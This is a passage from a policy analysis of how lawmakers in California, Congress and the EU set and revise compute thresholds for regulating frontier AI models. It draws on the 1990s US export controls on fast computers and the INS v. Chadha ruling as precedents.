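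A change can also take much longer than usual. If the Department leaves Anthropic's disclosure out of its first report, the next one is due on 1 January 2028, and an ordinary bill based on that report would take effect on 1 January 2029. By then, the largest training runs would be 18 to 29 times their present size if growth continued at the same rate. A veto would add at least another year. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law of this kind, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

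The Legislature still doesn't settle every question about the metric. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data or the "parent" models used in distillation, both of which the European Commission's guidelines cover in detail. A California developer whose compute total depends on either has to interpret the statute, and may find out whether it was right only if the Attorney General sues. The Legislature could write a detailed counting rule into the law, but would then have to pass another bill whenever training methods changed.

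### Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definition of a frontier model, and New York changed its RAISE Act in March to match, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A new California law would not change the threshold in either of the other states. If California alone lowered its threshold, developers would have to track two definitions, so each legislature has a reason to wait for the others.

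The federal proposals also start from 10²⁶ but differ on who could change it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft followed California closely and would have had the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, send Congress annual recommendations from 2028 for updating the same three definitions.

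CAISI would have been better equipped for this than California's Department of Technology. It would have received incident reports and independent audits of large developers, and its director had to consider both before making recommendations. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let the agency pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

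The draft also gave the Commerce Department some indirect influence over the metric by letting it issue regulations on when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification". The draft's definition of a frontier model includes the compute a developer uses for substantial modifications, so these regulations might have affected which models crossed the 10²⁶ threshold without changing the threshold itself.

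In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced this part of the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold by regulation, along with the revenue and spending figures that determine which developers have the heaviest duties. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation was published. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page showed the bill still in a House committee.

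*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Only Congress could extend the rules to models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The required review would only have to determine whether an increase was justified. The restriction is odd because the bill requires the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone build a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

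The restriction makes more sense if the aim is to keep the number of regulated companies small. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A one-way power protects developers from an official who wants to regulate more of them, but the public's only protections from an official who wants to regulate fewer are the bill's criteria and the 180-day wait.

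### The dispute over a 10²⁵ threshold

Anthropic wants Congress to set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in these bills. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that this would also cover smaller firms. Anthropic replies that very capable models now fall below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Both claims are plausible. At the chip speed and utilisation in the European Commission's worked example, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $11 million, compared with $112 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. Far more companies can afford the smaller run. But the present threshold leaves out most of this year's Claude models, including some at the frontier.

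How much a lower threshold would hurt small firms depends on the duties attached to it. California's revenue test would still exempt them from the heaviest ones. A smaller developer that crossed the line would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short document with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. These duties would cost little for a company that has just spent $11 million on a training run. Sacks's objection would be stronger against a law that required every covered developer to pay for independent audits.

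Each side also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Venture capitalists invest in young companies, which are worth more if they can grow without new legal duties. Anthropic is asking for a rule that would bind it too, but it may find the rule cheaper to follow than a competitor with no safety framework would, because the competitor would have to write one. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told California legislators that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

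Given these interests, legislators can't take either side's preferred number on trust, though the interests don't show that either side is wrong. Few legislators have the staff to work out a better number.

### Accountability, delay and lobbying

The main argument for leaving the decision to legislators is that a threshold determines who has to obey the law. Moving it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations could impose duties on dozens of companies that had none before, and in a democracy the people who make that choice should have to answer to voters. A legislature debates in public and records its votes. It can also change the duties at the same time as the threshold, which an official who controls only the threshold can't do. Developers also can't challenge a threshold set by statute on the ground that an agency exceeded its powers.

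Another advantage is stability. A developer planning a training run for next spring can be fairly confident that California's threshold will still be 10²⁶ when the run finishes. If legislators decide to change it, the developer will normally see the bill months before it takes effect. It is also harder for a governor to redefine the metric to help or punish one company, because the change would need majorities in both houses.

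The history of SB 53 suggests that voters can learn less from the vote than they might expect. The Senate approved an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 before Wiener added the main duties on developers. The amendment that removed the Attorney General's power appeared six days before the September hearing, along with a dozen other changes, and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Legislators then voted on the bill as a whole, so voters couldn't tell from the result whether a particular senator supported the change to the update clause.

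Lobbying also affected the numbers. On 7 July 2025 Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules that gave $100 million in annual revenue as a possible threshold. Nine days later the Assembly committee's analysis cited that proposal and proposed adding the same figure to SB 53. By September the figure had risen to $500 million, which staff described as another response to the opposition. This didn't satisfy the Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who had consistently argued that the law should depend on a model's risk and not its developer's size. There may have been good reasons for $500 million, but neither analysis contains a calculation of how many developers each figure would cover.

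Some of the people involved also misunderstood the metrics. The September analysis describes SB 1047's threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations per second, but the threshold was a total number of operations, not a speed. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, criticized the July draft of SB 53 for using a compute cost of $100 million as its threshold. That figure was in SB 1047 but not in the draft's definition. Neither mistake reached the final law, which gives the unit correctly. But a legislature would face much harder questions if it had to choose between counting rules for distillation.

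Delay is the most serious problem. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, when, according to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had crossed it. At least six state and federal bills have since kept the same number. At a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs would have grown 64- to 125-fold over that time. Some legislators wanted to match other laws, and a few may have thought 10²⁶ was still right, but it is unlikely that so many separate assessments of the technology would all have arrived at the same figure.

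The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it regularly. The proposal leaves open whether CAISI's updates would bind developers or go back to Congress for a vote. If Congress had to approve each update, CAISI's work would improve the evidence but would not speed up the decision.

Requiring a vote makes it difficult to change a metric for convenience, but it also helps companies keep an outdated threshold that benefits them. A developer whose models fall just below 10²⁶ only has to stop an amending bill once, in a committee, on the floor of either house or at the governor's desk, while the bill's supporters have to win at every stage.

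An expiry date would give legislators a reason to act. The main transparency duties in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have lapsed three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, Congress would have received two sets of recommendations, in January 2028 and January 2029, before it had to decide. Companies could no longer rely on inaction to keep the old threshold, but those that wanted no law could end the duties by blocking renewal. Legislators who only wanted to change the threshold would have to win support for the whole law again.

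## Letting the executive change the number after notice to the legislature

In 1997 Congress tried a quicker arrangement for export controls on fast computers. It let the President change a threshold after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. By March 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush had raised the threshold five times, from 2,000 units of computing speed to 190,000. Congress's investigators found gaps in the President's reasons each time, but all five increases took effect.

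The export controls are the closest precedent for a training compute threshold that a government could change by itself. They also used a technical measurement as a stand-in for dangerous capability, and faster hardware kept making it outdated.

### How the export controls worked

The US government worried that China, Russia and other countries would use American computers to design nuclear weapons, missiles and submarines. It rated computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which is a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, explains that a high rating indicates a machine's theoretical speed, not how well it runs a given program.

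From 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. American companies could sell computers of any speed to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and almost none to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq. Most disputes were about tier 3, which had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an export licence, but sales to military buyers needed a licence if the computer was above 2,000 MTOPS.

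That distinction depended on the seller knowing who the buyer was. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by Congress's research service. A Chinese military institute obtained a Sun Microsystems machine through a distributor in Hong Kong.

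Congress responded to reports of this kind with section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the section as later amended. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the government's arms control agency. The exporter needed a licence only if one of them objected in writing within ten days.

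The President could replace the 2,000 figure after consulting the same departments. He had to send a report to four congressional committees and then wait 180 days, which Congress cut to 60 in October 2000. The report had to cover at least:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one
- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

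*Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) notes that changes to export rules count as a military or foreign affairs function, so the Commerce Department did not have to publish a proposal and invite comments first. Congress was therefore the main outside check.

### The notification level and the licensing level

The waiting period applied only to the notification level, above which exporters had to tell the government about a sale in advance. The Commerce Department's regulations set the licensing level, above which every buyer in tier 3 needed a licence, and the President could raise that level immediately. The table shows both levels in MTOPS.

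| Notification level | Announced | Report sent to Congress | Took effect | Licensing level for civilian buyers in the same announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | In section 1211 itself | None needed | Law enacted 18 November 1997 | 7,000 (since 1996) |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | 27 July 1999 | 23 January 2000 | 12,300 |
| 12,500 | 1 February 2000 | 15 February 2000 | 14 August 2000 | 20,000 |
| 28,000 | 3 August 2000 | 30 August 2000 | 26 February 2001 | 28,000 |
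| 85,000 | 10 January 2001 | January 2001 | 20 March 2001 | 85,000 |
| 190,000 | 2 January 2002 | 2 January 2002 | 3 March 2002 | 190,000 |

The notification level rose more than 40-fold between January 2000 and March 2001. Exporters waited 180 days for the 28,000 level, and the 85,000 level replaced it after only 22 days.

The January 2001 change shows how much the President could do without waiting. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), the licensing level rose to 85,000 MTOPS on 19 January, Clinton's last full day in office. From then on, a company could sell an 80,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China without applying for a licence, but it still had to notify the government beforehand and allow ten days for objections. The notice requirement ended on 20 March.

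The waiting period therefore applied only to the weaker of the two controls, and the President could relax the stronger one immediately. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for changes to the counting rule. The Bush administration did wait in 2002, delaying both levels until 3 March, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2002).

### What the President's reports left out

By 1999 the original threshold of 2,000 MTOPS was clearly out of date. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists single processors from AMD and Motorola, already on sale that October, that exceeded it. Exporters were notifying the government about machines with one ordinary chip.

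The July 1999 report was weak on the harder question of how far to raise the levels. It covered foreign supply and military uses, but instead of assessing the effect on national security, it discussed how important a strong computer industry was to the United States. The administration argued that no level was safe because computers of every speed had military uses, so the government should control only the machines that were not yet too widely available to control. GAO found that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so it could not tell whether the new levels followed from the argument.

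The 12,300 licensing level matched the expected speed of a computer with eight Intel processors, due in mid-2000. The Defense Department told GAO that companies would make millions of four- and eight-processor machines. But an industry study the department had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines. Buyers also had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors, which made the machines easier to track than the administration had suggested.

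The August 2000 report to Congress had larger gaps. It mentioned 22 of the 172 military applications that a 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified as running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Defense officials drew on three of the study's ten categories because they lacked the resources to do their own review. They did not say how any of the 22 applications would affect national security.

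The Defense Department replied that the military used computers almost everywhere and that examples were enough to show this. It had a point about the list, since naming another 150 applications would not have shown Congress which exports were dangerous. The missing security assessment was a more serious problem. The administration assured Congress that most tier 2 and 3 countries were unlikely to use these computers for military purposes, but the 1998 study had said that the government lacked the intelligence to judge which countries could do so.

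GAO's Susan Westin told a Senate committee that the January 2001 report again failed to cover all the military uses or assess their effect on security, according to LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls*.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS looks most like a convenient redefinition. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The President's report then named ten companies that it said would be selling 32-processor servers of about that speed by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that, as of May, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had not studied foreign supply because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

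The increase also gave American companies an advantage over their competitors. The United States belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its other members kept their computer threshold at 28,000 MTOPS, so their companies needed licences for machines that American companies could now sell without one.

The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticisms but thought the decision was still right, because buyers could link smaller computers together to get the same power. If that was true, the President had made a defensible change for partly false reasons. GAO could find the errors because section 1211 had required the administration to put its reasons in writing, including the names of ten companies that anyone could contact.

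### Why Congress didn't stop the changes

All five increases took effect, none more than a day late. Congress could have stopped one only by passing a law, because the US Constitution doesn't allow it to cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. The President could have vetoed that law, and overriding the veto would have required a two-thirds vote in each house.

Congress also left itself very little time to review changes. When the wait was 180 days, GAO published its review of the July 1999 report 79 days before the new notification level took effect. Its written review of the February 2000 report came four months after that level took effect, but it reviewed the August 2000 report 70 days before the change. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days and ordered GAO to review every future report. A Senate committee heard GAO's views on the 85,000 level five days before it took effect.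 GAO published its review of the 190,000 level in August 2002, five months after that change took effect.

Fred Thompson, chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, complained at its hearing on the 85,000 level that Congress was "still flying blind" (*High Performance Computer Export Controls*, 2001). Senator Robert Bennett was more worried about restricting American companies while competitors in Japan, Europe and China made comparable chips. The lack of a vote against the increases doesn't show that the procedure failed, since many members may have agreed with them. A President might also have asked for larger or earlier increases if he had not had to explain them to Congress.

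Some evidence suggests that Congress valued the procedure. In May 2003 the House rejected an amendment to repeal section 1211 and the related controls by 217 votes to 207, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. But a majority that wants to keep a reporting duty isn't necessarily willing to pass a law against a particular increase, and this majority was far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

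### What the wait cost exporters

The wait seems to have harmed exporters little. GAO found that the government approved 4,092 fast computers for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999. At that rate, companies would have sold about 1,100 during a 180-day wait. The average speed was about 3,600 MTOPS, so many of these machines would have needed no notice if the 6,500 MTOPS level had taken effect immediately.

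The Commerce Department estimated that each notice or post-shipment report took 15 minutes. If all 1,100 machines had needed both, the whole industry would have spent about 550 hours on paperwork. The ten-day pause before each sale was probably more inconvenient.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. Tier 3 countries bought only 6% of American exports of fast computers from January 1996 to September 1997. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licences to export machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15, according to GAO. Industry representatives told the Defense Department that China was the market that mattered in the long term. But the President's 1999 report contained no evidence that licensing, let alone the lighter duty to give notice, was a significant burden.

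That duty also gave the government useful information. Of the 113 machines approved for India in the 1997–1999 figures, 79 had needed a licence, either because the exporter knew of a sensitive buyer or because an agency objected to the notice. For China, 48 of 1,924 had needed one. Once the notification and licensing levels were the same, agencies could no longer review sales below that level before they happened.

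### How clusters undermined the metric

Raising the number did not fix a deeper problem with MTOPS. By 1999 engineers could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on a single task. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the President announced the following year. Each part fell below the threshold, so a buyer could import them all without a licence and assemble the cluster afterwards.

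Linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost, according to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis that GAO cites. The President's August 2000 report discussed clusters but did not mention that they had already passed the new threshold. GAO observes that Congress would have seen that the controls were ineffective if the report had included this fact.

Clusters weren't a perfect substitute for single fast computers. Some problems can't be split among machines working at the same time, and users had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines without the manufacturer's software. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that the two were not equivalent. In 2000 GAO had called the whole system ineffective because of clusters, but in 2002 it cited this analysis to argue against the higher threshold. Both positions are reasonable if clusters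 could do much, though not all, of the dangerous work, but the government had never determined which work they could do.

MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data reached the processor from memory. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

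GAO collected 12 ideas for replacing MTOPS or protecting national security in other ways. One was to tie the threshold to the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers. This is similar to the AI proposals to tie a compute threshold to the largest training runs. Another was to count processors, but the advisory committee thought this was no more accurate than MTOPS, and engineers didn't agree on what counted as one processor.

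Section 1211 let the President set a new level of "composite theoretical performance", the quantity that MTOPS measures, but not choose a different quantity. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in July 2002 that replacing or abolishing the MTOPS metric would need a change in the law. A 1995 study for the government had called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. Over the next ten years, two Presidents repeatedly raised the MTOPS level, even though experts no longer thought MTOPS was worth measuring.

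In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, approved a replacement for MTOPS called "adjusted peak performance", which the United States adopted in 2006. The new metric covers additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and is measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson, writing in January 2006, thought that Congress might have to approve the switch because the reporting duty referred to MTOPS. Critics objected that a teraflop threshold replaced one measure of speed with another. A buyer could still link machines that each fell below the threshold.

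### A notice period for AI thresholds

A government that could change an AI threshold after a notice period would have little trouble keeping up with the technology. At recent rates, the largest training runs grow by 26% to 30% in 60 days and roughly double in 180 days, far less than they grow in California's usual 19 months. Preparing the change also takes time, but the Clinton administration made four increases in about 18 months.

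The precedent is less encouraging about redefinitions made for convenience. Suppose a President wanted to raise a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to help a company whose model fell between the two. Under a rule like section 1211, he would have to publish the plan and his reasons, and competitors, researchers and reporters could check them before the change took effect. That might deter him if the reasons were embarrassing enough. But he could still sign an inadequate report, wait 60 days and veto any bill to block the change.

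Sixty days is also very little time to pass a law. Even the final stage of SB 53 took California 83 days. With 180 days, as in the FRONTIER Act, a legislature has a realistic chance to act, and its investigators have time to finish their work first.

The same wait has different effects when the threshold goes down. Section 1211 made the President wait whether he raised or lowered the level. If a government lowered an AI threshold because smaller models had become dangerous, developers could release such models during the notice period, before the new duties applied. But developers need some time to write safety policies and arrange tests, so abolishing the wait would be unfair to them. A legislature could require incident reports immediately and give developers longer to meet the other duties.

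The waiting period after notice should apply to changes in the counting rule as well as the threshold. The executive should also be able to replace the metric, with a longer wait if necessary, so that officials don't spend years adjusting a number that is no longer useful.

Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the government leaves a required question unanswered. For an AI threshold, the questions might be which models fall between the old and new figures, what dangerous capabilities those models have, and what harm is likely if their developers have fewer duties. GAO suggested in 2002 that Congress consider making full compliance with the reporting law a condition of any further change. Somebody independent of the President would then have to judge whether a report was complete. Nobody had that job under section 1211, and in practice even an incomplete report started the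 waiting period.

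## Letting a regulator change the metric unless the legislature objects

The European Union gives its legislators a stronger check than Congress had over computer exports. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, but either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change by its own vote. France asked the Commission to use this power in January 2025. Eighteen months later the threshold had not changed, for reasons other than the veto.

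### From a draft to a new threshold

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to amend its "non-essential" elements. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power, and the essential political choices stay with the legislators. Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the Commission this power over the compute threshold, and Article 97 sets out the procedure:

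1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Neither the experts nor the public can block the change.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend the period by three months. If both tell the Commission earlier that they won't object, the wait ends.
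4. If neither objects in time, the new threshold becomes law.

The change therefore takes effect if the legislature does nothing, and an objection needs a large majority. In Parliament, 361 of the 720 members have to vote for it, however many turn up. In July 2022 some members tried to stop a delegated act that classed certain gas and nuclear investments as environmentally sustainable. Their objection got 278 votes in favour and 328 against. Parliament then had 705 members, so the objection needed 353 votes and would have failed even if nobody had voted against it.

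To block a change in the Council, 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, have to object. France and Germany together have about a third of the population, so with a couple of allies they could keep the Council from blocking a higher threshold. Blocking a lower one there would be much harder for them, because they would need 18 other governments to join them.

The Council does sometimes object. In July 2019 it rejected a delegated act on how cars should exchange safety messages with each other and with roadside equipment. Twenty-one governments opposed the act, largely because it favoured a Wi-Fi standard over 5G mobile technology. Volkswagen had backed Wi-Fi, while BMW and Deutsche Telekom wanted 5G. An AI metric could similarly divide large companies over a technical choice.

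The procedure is fairly quick once the Commission has adopted an act. At recent rates, the largest training runs grow by 41% to 50% during the normal three-month wait.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, by the same majorities. But revocation doesn't cancel acts already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁷ and Parliament missed the deadline to object, revoking the power would leave 10²⁷ in place, and only a new law could then lower it. If neither institution revokes the power, it lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically for another five years, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months beforehand.

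Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend the thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators. In its published answers about the Act, the Commission says it could adjust the existing threshold or introduce additional ones. It could, for example, add a capability test that brought efficient models under the presumption of systemic risk. Dropping training compute altogether would be hard to justify as "supplementing" the benchmarks and indicators, and would probably need a new law.

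### Eighteen months of pressure

In a government document dated 20 January, France asked the Commission to update the threshold, along with the criteria and indicators for systemic risk, before developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). France also asked for a pause in new legislation. A delegated act suited both requests, because it would change who had to obey the law without reopening the law.

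The Commission had only about 100 days from the date on the French document to adopt the act. It had to do so by 2 May for a three-month objection period to end by 2 August.

An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act and raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, ideally before August. It argued that the lower threshold risked covering less capable models than legislators had intended.

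By July, Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms. That is a self-interested reason to change the threshold, but experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also thought it was out of date and supported revising it. They also wanted a rebuttal mechanism to let developers argue that their models didn't belong in the category, although the Act already contained a limited one.

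The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of EU digital law. In February 2026 an internal list of its priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had moved other items down the list, including criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

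Legislators then had a chance to change the compute threshold themselves when they amended large parts of the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744. They rewrote three paragraphs of Article 97 to give the Commission additional powers, but kept the same five-year term, right to revoke and objection periods for its power to change the threshold. In the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, Article 51, which contains the threshold, is unchanged.

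At recent growth rates, the largest training runs would have grown 8- to 11-fold between the French request and that date. California's usual procedure takes about as long. The EU had a much faster procedure but didn't use it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that in autumn the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to make AI regulation tougher, and that the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, had only about 40 people in its safety unit. The newsletter also reports a complaint by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast-moving technology. Parliament can block an amendment to the threshold, but it can't adopt one unless the Commission first proposes a new law.

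It isn't clear that the Commission should have done what France and Germany asked. A higher threshold would have left its small staff with fewer models to supervise. But a threshold of 10²⁶, set in August 2025 as the industry paper proposed, would have been out of date within about a year, because the presumption would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. The Commission avoided this mistake by leaving the threshold unchanged, though it may not have foreseen it.

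### Whether anyone can enforce "shall"

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This creates a duty, but the words "when necessary" largely let the Commission decide when it applies. The Act sets no date, and according to LexisNexis, the Commission may choose when to adopt such measures if a law doesn't specify the timing.

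If the Commission fails to act, Article 265 of the EU treaty allows a member state, Parliament or the Council to formally call on it to do so. If the Commission hasn't stated its position within two months, they can sue it in the EU courts.

Sweden won a case like this in December 2015. An EU law on biocides (chemicals that kill pests and germs) had required the Commission to adopt a delegated act by 13 December 2013 setting criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Commission missed the deadline, partly because it chose to study the economic effects first, and the court ruled that it had broken the law. The court could declare that the Commission had to act, but it couldn't write the criteria itself, and the Commission didn't adopt them until September 2017, 21 months after the judgment and almost four years late.

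A case about the AI threshold would be weaker. There is no missed deadline, so a judge would have to decide whether a change was necessary, and it would be hard to say even whether the threshold should go up or down. Article 51(3) mentions both better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it.

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which gives some support to those who want a higher threshold. The European Commission expects this level to change over time, as it explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A government could argue that a threshold which covers many ordinary models no longer fits the definition. But the Commission could reply that the threshold only creates a presumption, which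 developers of ordinary models can rebut.

Companies would struggle even to bring the case. The treaty lets them complain when an EU institution fails to address an act to them, but a new threshold would apply to everyone.

### Changes that avoid the veto

The Commission had less trouble changing figures that don't need a delegated act. It used guidelines to set its 10²³ FLOP indicator for general-purpose models and the rules for counting compute toward the 10²⁵ threshold. It opened a public consultation on 22 April 2025, presented a version to member states on 30 June and published the final text on 18 July. This took 87 days, slightly less than the normal objection period for a delegated act, and neither Parliament nor the Council could veto the guidelines.

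The European Commission raised the general-purpose indicator tenfold and explained why in a footnote to the final guidelines. It had decided that the smaller models among the draft's examples, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The reason is sensible, but the case shows that such a large change can require little explanation.

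Another threshold determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties as a provider. The draft set it at a third of 10²² FLOP, as Pinsent Masons reports. The final version sets it at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the change raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, from 3.3 × 10²¹ to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission wanted to treat large and small models equally, since the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

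The industry paper also objected to a draft rule that added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. If the total passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the modified model could count as posing systemic risk. The final guidelines on modified models contain no such rule. Suppose another company trains V4-Pro further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, but the company normally has no duties as a provider under the guidelines because it used less than a third of the original compute. If DeepSeek did the same training itself, the Commission would add that compute to the original compute, and V4-Pro would be over the threshold.

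The industry paper had less success with its request that the Commission stop counting the compute used to generate any synthetic data. The Commission exempted only publicly accessible data.

These guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission is the only body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that disagreed with a counting rule would have to risk a fine and argue its case in court. The AI Office can also publish even less formal guidance. In June 2026 it published an FAQ page that covers, among other things, how the compute threshold affects classification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

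The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold for the heavier duties, after considering criteria such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

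The Commission can also exempt a model above the threshold. When notifying the Commission, a developer can argue that its model is an exception and lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't base its case on its own safeguards, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a risk that somebody has to manage.

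In these cases the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold and how it compares with the most advanced current models. A developer with a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP will therefore have a better argument each year as the most advanced models improve. The Commission could in effect raise the threshold by accepting many such arguments.

| Route | What the Commission can change | Waiting period | Can Parliament or the Council block it? |
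|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The 10²⁵ threshold, or additional benchmarks and indicators | Three months, or six if extended | Yes, either of them |
| Guidelines | Counting rules, the 10²³ indicator and the one-third indicator | None | No |
| Designation | The status of one model below the threshold | None | No |
| Accepted rebuttal | The status of one model above the threshold | None | No |

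A veto over every decision of this kind would be a mistake. If tests showed that a small model was dangerous, the Commission would need to designate it at once, and the developer could still challenge the decision in court. But the counting rules apply to everyone, and changing them can move many models across the threshold, so the legislature could require a delegated act for any change. Developers would then wait at least three months longer for answers to new questions about techniques such as distillation.

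### Why Congress can't copy the European veto

Congress had similar powers until a case about Jagdish Rai Chadha, who came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974, but the law allowed either house of Congress to cancel the suspension. In December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote.

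In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the House had no such power. The House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which the Court treated as making law. The Constitution requires both houses to pass a law and then present it to the President, who can veto it. The House's resolution met neither requirement.

Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the ruling threatened nearly 200 other legal provisions. Congress had used the legislative veto to delegate power without losing control of it. White thought legislators would now have to either write impossibly detailed laws or leave important choices to the executive. Legislators face much the same choice when they write AI thresholds into law.

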